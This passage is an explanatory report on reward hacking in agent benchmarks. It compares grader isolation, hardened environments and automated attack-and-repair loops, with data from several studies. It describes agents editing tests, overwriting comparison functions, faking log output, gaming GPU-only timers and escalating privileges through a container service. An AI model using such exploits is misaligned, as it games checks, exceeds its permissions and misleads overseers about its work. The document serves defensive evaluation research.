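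If an agent can cause infrastructure failures on purpose, rerunning invalid attempts could give it extra chances. For example, a submission that used up all the memory on the grading machine might look like a hardware problem. Giving each container and each Oracle its own memory limit lets the grader attribute such a failure to the submission. Publishing the number of invalid attempts alongside the score would also make it easier to notice an agent whose runs break down unusually often.

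Training needs the same separation, since an ordinary programming error can otherwise stop the whole process. *Kevin* ran each submitted GPU program in a sandbox so that an illegal memory access, which could otherwise crash the training run, would affect only the attempt that caused it.

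## How many exploits isolation and other design changes remove

Two 2026 studies found large reductions from design changes like these, but they counted different things. Zheng and colleagues worked out which past exploit attempts each isolation measure would have made impossible. Thaman changed an environment and ran agents in it again.

### Six isolation measures and 419 recorded exploits

The 419 exploit episodes in Zheng and colleagues' corpus came from 178 task packages, each a fixed version of a task with its files and grader. Terminal-Bench 3 supplied 146 of the packages, SkillsBench 22 and ClawsBench 10. The researchers considered six isolation measures separately and recorded whether each removed an exploit route by construction or only narrowed it.

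The results are shares of packages, reported separately for each of the seven dimensions. A package counts as fixed on a dimension only if the measure removes the route in every episode that used that dimension. Suppose one agent edited the tests in the order task and another altered a library that the tests load. Read-only test files would stop the first agent but not the second, so the package would still count as exposed.

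| Measure, used alone | Share of exposed packages that it fixes |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | 82% to 95% on each of I1 to I4 |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of what a separate environment achieves on I1 |
| Unprivileged user for the agent | About half on I1 and I2 |
| Read-only task files | A third on I2 (only narrows I3 and I4) |
| Restricted system calls and privileges | 2% |
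| No network access | 2% |

I1 stands for exposed information, I2 for control over something that belongs to the grader, I3 for undeclared files in the handoff, I4 for a reward from an untrusted source, and I6 for leaks through logs and leftover files. Only the separate environment removed any routes in I3, I4 or I6. Neither a fresh environment for every attempt nor limits on computing resources removed any routes.

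No measure affected I5 (failures that earn a reward) or I7 (semantic adequacy). Both depend on how the grader interprets a result, whereas isolation only controls who can reach the grader and its files.

The zero for I5 needs a qualification. In 34 episodes, an exploit began with the grader's files or the handoff and ended with a grader that failed open. A separate environment would probably have stopped many of these exploits at the first step.

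The figures for the last two measures are low because nearly all the exploits in this corpus stayed inside the container, so they do not show that these measures are unimportant. Restricting privileges fixed only two packages, both of which involved an escape through the service that manages the container.

Zheng and colleagues describe one such escape from a SkillsBench task. The agent ran as an unprivileged user and could not write to the output folder, but the managing service accepted requests from inside the container without a password. The agent used this service to act as an administrator and place a file in the folder. The grader rejected the file, so the attempt received no reward. However, the weakness was in the software that ran the benchmark and did not appear in any task file, so every benchmark on the same setup would share it.

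The top row also doesn't measure the share of exploits that a separate environment stops, because a package can be fixed on I1 to I4 and still have tests that a hard-coded answer passes. Some percentages are based on few cases. Only 38 packages were exposed on I4, so each one changes that figure by about 2.6 percentage points.

### What the formal model guarantees

Zheng and colleagues also tested the measures on a formal model, a mathematical description of the ways an evaluation can proceed. They wrote it in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called TLC then explored every state the model could reach.

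The model follows the six stages from setup to release. Its state records the current stage and a few facts, such as which protected items the agent has seen or changed, what it submitted, what the grader received, and where the reward came from. Six kinds of event can change this state:

- an item becomes visible to the agent or another party;
- someone changes an item;
- a declared file crosses the handoff;
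- the grader runs;
- the framework reads the reward;
- the environment releases a log or other information.

A state is bad if it violates any of the dimensions I1 to I6. The model has no such rule for semantic adequacy and only records it as a question for review.

TLC ran three checks. A safe configuration must never reach a bad state. At least one honest run must be able to finish, because a model that blocked every action would also pass the first check. An unsafe configuration should reach a bad state, and TLC then lists the steps that led there. For an order task with writable tests, the list would show the agent changing the tests while it worked.

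Each weakness in the model can be switched off separately. To test an isolation measure, the researchers switched off only the weaknesses it addresses and used TLC to check which parts of each dimension then held. A separate grading environment fully protected I1, I3 and I4. It also protected I2, except against control that the agent gains through the network. The package server that agents altered in OpenAI's evaluations seems to be one such route. Running the agent as an unprivileged user protected I1 only if the task's author had also set the right permissions on the hidden files.

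A separate environment reduces exposure the most in both the formal and the measured results, but the size of the reduction differs. In the recorded exploits, it left 5% to 18% of packages exposed on I1 to I4, including on dimensions that the formal model treats as fully protected.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to simplifications in the model, which sorts all items into a few classes. The web, the task prompt and a mailbox that the agent must search for its task all count as public, so no switch can protect an answer in any of them. The model also treats a submitted file as having no inner parts, but a real file can carry something harmful through a permitted handoff, as did the Lean source file that turned off the proof check.

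The formal guarantee therefore depends on every item being in the right class and every permitted file being harmless. The recorded exploits show how often real tasks failed to meet those conditions.

### Separation against agents that look for another route

The recorded exploits cannot show what an agent would do if its first exploit were blocked. An agent that could not reach the tests might have looked for a weakness in the handoff instead. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, where they moved grading into a separate environment and then ran new attacks.

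They did this for 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Their software ran each task's reference solution in a disposable workspace, recorded which files the solution changed, and used that list to draw up the handoff. This first version was deliberately broad and usually included the whole working folder.

Three models then tried to earn the reward without doing the task. They attacked with no help, with a guide to publicly documented exploits, or with access to the grader's code. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of deliberate exploit attempts that obtained the reward) before and after separation. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each rewarded attempt was an exploit or a legitimate solution.

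| Attacking model | No help | Documented exploits | Grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% | 95.4% → 18.3% | 99.3% → 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% | 88.2% → 3.9% | 82.4% → 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% | 23.2% → 3.3% | 83.3% → 78.4% |

Separation worked best against documented exploits, cutting their success rates by 81% to 96%, but made little difference when the attacker could read the grader's code. The condition with documented exploits is the closest to the study of recorded exploits, since both concern exploits that someone had already found.

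After separation, all three models did worse with the guide than with no help. The guide probably led them to spend their attempts on exploits that no longer worked. A developer who tested a separate environment only with known exploits would therefore overestimate how secure it was.

These results do not refute the figure of 82% to 95%, because the two studies measured different things. Zeng and colleagues counted every successful exploit, including those that relied on weak tests, which separation cannot fix. Their handoff also included far more than it needed to. In a task to repair the astronomy library Astropy, it copied the whole project folder into the new container, so the agent's tests could replace the genuine ones. Handing over only the repaired file would have prevented this.

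Separation did not make the tasks harder to solve honestly. All three models' success rates rose by about one percentage point, but the researchers had kept only tasks that another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could still solve after separation, which excluded tasks that the change had broken.

They found a similar pattern in two other collections. On 155 automatically generated terminal tasks from SETA, separation reduced Opus 5's unaided success rate from 90.1% to 62.8%. On 53 KernelBench tasks, where they also moved the timer into a separate process, the rate fell from 93.1% to 3.1%. With the grader's code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 92.5% of its KernelBench attempts.

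### Four changes to the Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman tested agents whose instructions asked them to complete the task, without telling them to look for exploits or mentioning evaluation or monitoring. Most of the 13 models were from 2025. The baseline environment has grading scripts in the workspace and the grader's metadata next to the task's inputs, which Thaman says is common practice. The hardened version makes four changes, which Thaman also tested one at a time.

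| Environment | What changes | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 6.5% | – |
| Randomised outputs | File names vary, or a random token must pass through intermediate files | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | The grader requires evidence that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | The agent sees only the inputs it needs | 4.1% | 36.9% |
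| Hardened boundaries | The grader runs outside the container, fails closed, accepts only strict formats and protects its files | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | All of the above | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Together, the four changes reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 6.6. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, which is not a statistically significant difference.

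The stable success rate suggests that the changes did little harm to honest work and that few of the agents' successes had depended on exploits. Some agents could solve the task properly once the exploit was gone, as o3 did in the log task after Thaman removed the metadata folder. Other exploits had never counted as successes, because the grader recomputed the results and rejected invented ones.

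The single-change results show how much the four changes overlap. If each stopped a fixed share of exploits regardless of the others, the rate with all four would be the baseline multiplied by the share that each leaves:

6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58 ≈ 1.3%

The observed rate of 0.8% is somewhat lower, so the changes may overlap less than they would by chance. But the gap is only half a percentage point, and Thaman gives no confidence intervals for the individual changes, so the difference could be noise.

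The four separate reductions of 1.3, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.7 points add up to 8.5 points. That is more than the combined reduction of 5.7 points and more than the entire baseline rate, so at least two of the changes must be able to stop some of the same exploits. For example, the random token and step verification could each catch a file left over from another instance of a task.

Dividing 8.5 by 5.7 gives about 1.5, so for each exploit that the full set stopped, there were on average about 1.5 changes that could each have stopped it alone. This assumes that agents do not switch to another exploit when a single change blocks the first. If some did, the single-change figures understate how many exploits each change blocked, and the true overlap is larger.

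Each change on its own left an exploit rate of at least 3.8%, so developers have good reason to combine them. It is less clear which to adopt first, because the three most effective changes differ by only 0.6 points and their order could easily change in another experiment.

### What the lower exploit rate measures

Thaman's rules flag exploit attempts in logged behaviour, whether or not they earned any reward. The fall from 6.5% to 0.8% therefore means that agents attempted exploits less often, but it does not show how many rewards in either version were undeserved.

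For reduced file access, part of the drop also comes from how the benchmark detects exploits. It counts reading the metadata folder as leakage, and the hardened version has no such folder. Agents can no longer reach the answers, but the measurement cannot show whether they would still look for them. Gui's experiment suggests that many would.

It is also unclear whether the most effective change, hardened boundaries, moved the grader out of the agent's reach. Thaman says the baseline had its grading scripts in the workspace, but elsewhere says the grader ran outside the agent's container in every run. If the second description is right, the benefit came from strict formats and protected files, not from moving the grader.

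The baseline exploit rate also has an unexplained discrepancy. Thaman describes 6.5% as an average across all models and tasks, but the 13 models' published exploit rates average only 4.6%. A different mix of easy and hard tasks is unlikely to explain the gap, because the models' success rates average 83.1%, almost exactly the baseline success rate. A fall from 4.6% to 0.8% would still be a reduction of more than 80%, so the main conclusion holds, although the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

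Thaman reports the effect of each change on all exploits together, not by category. Step verification presumably acts mainly on fabricated intermediate files, and reduced file access on leaked answers, but the published figures cannot confirm this or show which exploits made up the remaining 0.8%. Zheng and colleagues' results are more informative for a developer who wants to stop one family of exploits, although they did not come from new runs.

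### Harder tasks produce more exploits

Exploit rates also depend on task difficulty. Thaman prepared a harder version of each task in the main suite, with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder tasks.

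| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Across all 13 models, the average exploit rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The increases for the two Claude models that had no exploits on standard tasks are too small to be statistically significant individually, so the evidence is that rates consistently rose across models. Thaman attributes the increase to exploits becoming more attractive as the honest solution takes more work, even for models whose training normally suppresses them.

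This explanation requires that the harder tasks offer the same opportunities for exploits as the easier ones, and Thaman says they do. However, the harder tasks also contain more decoys, which the benchmark's access policy lists among the material that could tempt an agent away from the intended solution. Longer runs give an agent more chances to do something the rules flag. Some of the increase could therefore come from greater opportunity.

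*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem with decoys by planting the same two exploits at every level of difficulty. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. In each game, the model could find a hidden file with the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code, and the software recorded when it did either.

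The researchers made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the 15-puzzle by shuffling the tiles more. For most pairs of model and game, the exploit rate rose with difficulty. The individual rates are imprecise because there were only ten runs for each model, game and difficulty level, but the overall pattern supports Thaman's explanation.

Difficulty may also explain a jump in Thaman's results for chained tasks. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, became more common up to four, and rose sharply at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader judges on hidden data or other criteria the agent cannot check. Thaman suggests that agents turn to exploits when they can no longer tell whether their honest work is good enough. The five-step chain is also longer, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of hidden criteria from the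 effect of length.

Developers therefore cannot assume that a low exploit rate on easy tasks will hold on hard ones. This applies to the hardened environment too, because Thaman does not report its exploit rate on the harder tasks separately. Exploits that a design change has removed stay unavailable however hard the task becomes. The risk is greatest for exploits that a change has only partly blocked, since an agent that struggles with the task has more reason to look for a version that still works.

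## What repeated attack and repair of individual graders achieves

Developers can also look for the remaining exploits and repair the affected grader each time they find one. Three 2026 projects automated this work with language-model agents, one attacking the grader and another repairing it. In two of the projects, a third agent checks that honest work still passes. The task instructions stay the same, so nobody has to rebuild the benchmark.

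### BenchJack's exploits and repairs

After BenchJack lists a benchmark's flaws, it writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and an ordinary agent, and it can rely only on information and actions available to a model during a real test. BenchJack may not change the benchmark's files beforehand.

Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks this way. BenchJack found working exploits for all ten and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit passed every task in the database section but did not affect others.

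A coding agent then used the exploit and the list of flaws to patch each benchmark. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack ran new attacks on the patched versions, only four patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld (which tests desktop computer use) and SWE-bench Pro (longer software-engineering tasks). Within three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

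Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to design. When the agent and the grader share an environment or a process, the agent's code can change the place where a patch runs. They conclude that such benchmarks need a redesign because a patch cannot separate the agent from the grader.

This explanation fits Terminal-Bench well, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two groups, because the study's table lists isolation failure as a major flaw of SWE-bench Pro, one of the four successes. BenchJack both guided the repairs and measured their effect, so a rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The process has no solver, so these rates don't show whether the patched benchmarks still accept honest work.

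### How the hacker-fixer loop works

Zhong, Segal and colleagues published a loop with all three roles in June 2026. They call the agents the hacker, the fixer and the solver. The solver first gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers exclude the task if every attempt fails. The loop then repeats three steps, for up to ten rounds:

1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It gets three attempts, and after a failure it sees a summary of what went wrong. If all three fail, the loop declares the grader robust and stops.
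2. **Repair.** The fixer reads the record of the successful exploit and the grader's code. It can then edit the tests and the files that build the container, but not the task's instructions. If it decides that the hacker really did solve the task, it leaves the grader alone.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task honestly under the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

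In the order task, the hacker might start by hard-coding the totals for the sample files, and the fixer might respond by adding new order files. The hacker then has to find another exploit, such as changing the function that compares the totals. Each repair therefore leads the hacker to try weaknesses it had no reason to use before.

Access to the grader's code is one of two additions that help a hacker of limited ability find more exploits. The hacker has this access for the first eight rounds but not for the last ones, because agents in training or testing usually cannot see the grader. A hacker with access to the code found the KernelBench exploit that slowed the reference program.

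The other addition is a shared pool of defences. When a fixer writes a repair that would help other tasks, such as protection for a timer, it adds the repair to the pool. The loops for other tasks then skip their next attack and adopt the repair instead. No loop can skip two attacks in a row, so each keeps looking for weaknesses in its own task.

### Results on KernelBench and Terminal-Bench

Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer on both benchmarks. To test whether its repairs would hold against a stronger model, Zhong, Segal and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro attack the graders without seeing their code. Gemini 3.1 Pro received a description of a publicly reported exploit in some attempts and no help in others.

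| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a reported exploit | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without help | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench repairs also worked against Claude Opus 4.7, whose success rate without help fell from 61% to 0%. Repairs made by a weaker model can therefore stop stronger models, at least when the stronger models cannot read the grader.

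The KernelBench figures come from a single task, matrix multiplication, because all 100 tasks in the run use the same grader. The researchers collected 133 submissions based on 15 reported exploits and scored all of them with each version of the grader. This is a fair test against attackers that get no feedback, but it doesn't cover attackers that can try again after a failure.

The 98% pass rate for honest KernelBench programs also depends on an extra repair made after the loop finished. The loop's final grader rejected every honest submission from both models, so the loop by itself had not produced a usable grader. An attack success rate of zero is not enough to make a grader usable, because a grader that rejects every submission also has a rate of zero.

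The fault lay in the validation step. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference solution in place of a solver. The reference never calls the standard function for loading custom GPU code, so a patch that blocked this function still passed validation. The fixer for the matrix task later corrected the problem, but the next update from the shared pool restored the faulty patch. The extra repair gave the fixer an honest program that the grader had wrongly rejected. The fixer then relaxed two defences, and attack success stayed at zero.

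On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash also served as the solver, but the repaired graders still rejected more legitimate solutions than the originals did. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the model's gradients (the values that steer its training) with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking a sign that training had finished, but also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different objective.

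A patch can make a grader easier to attack. In a Terminal-Bench run where the hacker had the shared pool but couldn't read the grader, the success rate of reported exploits rose from 43% to 51%, not counting solutions that a model had filtered out as honest. Zhong, Segal and colleagues believe that this hacker never tried exploits of the reported kind, so the fixer didn't defend against them. The fixer's patches also added shell commands to the grader, which gave those exploits more to target.

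### Why KernelBench was easier to repair

One possible reason is that a single patch to KernelBench's shared grader protects every task. Some of the evidence supports this. The final grader for the matrix task contains repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own loop. When the hacker couldn't read the grader, adding the pool cut the success rate of reported exploits on KernelBench from 52% to 6%.

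But sharing explains only part of the result. With access to the grader and no pool, the matrix task's own loop brought the rate down to 2%, so one loop could nearly secure the grader on its own. Sharing made it easy to extend that protection to 100 tasks.

Terminal-Bench tasks also have much in common, because their graders use similar scripts to install and start the tests. All eight exploits reported in the Terminal-Bench experiment attack this common part, for example by replacing the shell or the Python program that runs the tests. This similarity was not enough to make the pool work especially well against them. Their success rate fell by only 11 percentage points, while the rate for attacks without help fell by more than half.

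Which of the agent's changes could affect grading probably mattered more. The KernelBench experiment scored only the submitted programs, so changes elsewhere in the agent's container had no effect. The Terminal-Bench tests ran in the container where the agent had worked, so the agent could still replace the programs that ran them.

In an October 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly, using the same eight exploits on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. After 15 rounds of repair in a shared container, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 82.0% of attempts with these exploits. Moving the grader to a separate environment, with no further repairs, reduced the rate to 18.3%. Separation and repair together reduced it to 5.2%.

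Another difference is that KernelBench checks correctness on every task by comparison with a reference program, while each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests. Strengthening the tests for one Terminal-Bench task therefore rarely helps another.

### Repair after separation

Zeng and colleagues test whether today's models can prepare graders for stronger future models, which they call weak-to-strong hardening. They first move grading into a separate environment, as described in the previous section, then run an improved version of the loop for up to 15 rounds. The hacker can always read the current grader and the list of files in the handoff. The fixer can change the grader, the agent's workspace or the handoff.

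Each repair must pass three checks. First, a model reviews the patch to confirm that it does not remove a meaningful test or change what the task requires. The loop then replays known honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a solver that has seen neither the grader nor a solution attempts the task.

This last check catches errors that the replays miss. In a task to build an image classifier, the fixer narrowed the handoff, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The fresh solver then wrote a program that needed one more file, which the new handoff left out. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer added the file to the list.

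GPT-5.6 Luna made the repairs on Terminal-Bench. The table shows how often three other models succeeded after separation alone and after separation plus repair.

| Model | Attack, no help | Attack, documented exploits | Attack, grader's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.1% → 12.1% | 18.3% → 5.2% | 96.1% → 63.1% | 94.4% → 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.9% → 7.8% | 3.9% → 2.3% | 89.9% → 49.3% | 91.2% → 92.5% |
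| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.9% → 8.2% | 3.3% → 1.0% | 78.4% → 40.2% | 81.4% → 79.1% |

Houlamy and colleagues cite this study when they say that the strongest attacker that reads the grader still succeeds in 63% of attempts. That figure, Opus 5's rate in the table, applies to tasks that Luna could both solve and exploit, so it does not estimate how vulnerable Terminal-Bench is overall.

Repair helped less on the automatically generated SETA tasks. Opus 5's attack success rate without help fell from 62.8% to 35.1%, and its honest pass rate fell from 96.3% to 90.3%.

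On KernelBench, where the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra made the repairs, attacks succeeded in at most 1.9% of attempts when the attackers could not see the grader's code. With the code, the three models succeeded in 44% to 81%. These graders were repaired separately from the ones in June, but the gap suggests that June's 0% depended on the attackers not knowing how grading worked. The repairs therefore fall short of Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a system to stay secure even when attackers know how it works.

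KernelBench also loses its advantage under this stricter test. When Opus 5 could read the repaired grader, it succeeded more often on KernelBench (81.1%) than on Terminal-Bench (63.1%). An attacker who knows exactly how the grader measures speed can look for work that the measurement misses.

### What more rounds of repair add

Repeated repair works better than a single large repair. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful exploits for each task and had the fixer address them all at once. Opus 5, given the grader's code, then exploited the repaired graders in 83.3% of attempts, or 72.5% without the checks that protect honest work. After the full loop, with the checks in place, it succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. The loop also used more computation, which could account for some of its advantage.

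The gains shrink with each round. Opus 5's success rate with the grader's code fell by 19 percentage points over the first two rounds and by only four points over the last five. More rounds would probably help a little, but the trend gives no reason to expect the rate to approach zero soon.

Much of the improvement came from changes to the handoff. When the fixer could edit the grader but not the list of submitted files, the final rate was 86.6%, compared with 63.1% when it could edit both. The loop therefore included some redesign, because the fixer narrowed each task's handoff after seeing how the hacker had misused it.

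### The case for patching

Automated repair is cheap. The model calls that Zeng and colleagues recorded cost an average of $1.45 per task for Terminal-Bench, $1.65 for SETA and $4.42 for KernelBench. Converting a task for SplitBench cost a median of about $10. Neither estimate covers every cost, but a developer could afford both repair and conversion at these prices.

Repair also works on tasks that SplitBench has to exclude, such as those with a speed target or a running process. Developers do not need a new framework and can start with the tasks that matter most.

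The strongest argument for repair is that it can improve weak tests. The loop can replace a weak test once the hacker has exposed it, whereas a redesign may carry such tests over, as SplitBench did in at least 34 tasks.

In one SETA task, the agent had to repair a program that manages other programs (workers) and shuts them down in an orderly way. The original tests looked for certain messages in a log, so the hacker wrote those messages without managing any workers. The fixer then made the grader observe the workers directly. The hacker responded by altering or imitating the workers, and after three more repairs the grader ran the submission under a restricted account and protected the workers' files from it. When Opus 5 was given the grader's code, all three of its attacks succeeded after separation, but all three failed after the repairs to the grader.

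The solver's honest attempts matter because it is easy to make a test stricter if it can also reject good work. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three checks on repairs, attacks succeeded less often, but the share of Opus 5's honest attempts that passed fell to 71.2%.

### The case against patching

The main objection is that a loop repairs only the exploits its hacker finds. In one KernelBench task, the agent had to calculate an average faster. After five repairs, the hacker failed three times in a row and the loop marked the grader as robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit. Its program did the calculation on the main processor, while the grader timed only the graphics processor.

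Zhong, Segal and colleagues reply that the hacker and the agent under test often come from the same generation of models and tend to find the same exploits. This is a reasonable defence of repair during training, where developers can update the hacker along with the model. It is a weaker defence for a published benchmark, which may stay in use for years while models improve. Access to the grader's code helps the hacker anticipate stronger models, but the success rates of attackers with the same access show how many exploits the hacker still misses.

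Repair can also become a long series of responses to one design flaw. In the task to repair the astronomy library Astropy, the fixer first accepted only the repaired file from the agent and added tests that the agent could not replace. The hacker's code then disabled a comparison function in a library that the tests used. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, which the hacker's code overwrote. Later exploits made up answers, skipped tests or ended the run early, and each led to another patch.

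Most of these exploits worked because the submitted code ran alongside the tests. Split verification would address them together by moving the comparison away from where that code runs. The patches still worked in this case. All three of Opus 5's attacks on the final version failed, even though it had the grader's code, while all three succeeded on the version that had received a single large repair.

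In SplitBench, 25% of completed attacks passed when the attacker could read the grading code. The difference between that figure and Opus 5's 63% doesn't measure the advantage of redesign over repair, because the test conditions also differed. Zeng and colleagues chose tasks that were already exploitable, and their attacker could read any expected answers written into the tests. SplitBench withheld the answers, used a different attacking model, and included tasks whether or not anyone had exploited them.

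Some tasks need a redesign however good the hacker is. Zhong, Segal and colleagues describe one in which the agent must securely erase a file by overwriting it several times. From inside the container, the result looks the same as that of an ordinary deletion, so no change to the tests would let them distinguish the two.

The experiments support separating the grader first and then repairing what remains. Repair in a shared container left the reported exploits largely intact, whereas repair after separation reduced every kind of attack on Terminal-Bench and SETA. Developers who prefer to redesign can also use the loop to find exploits. According to Zeng and colleagues, Terminal-Bench's official repository has adopted an earlier version to check its tasks.
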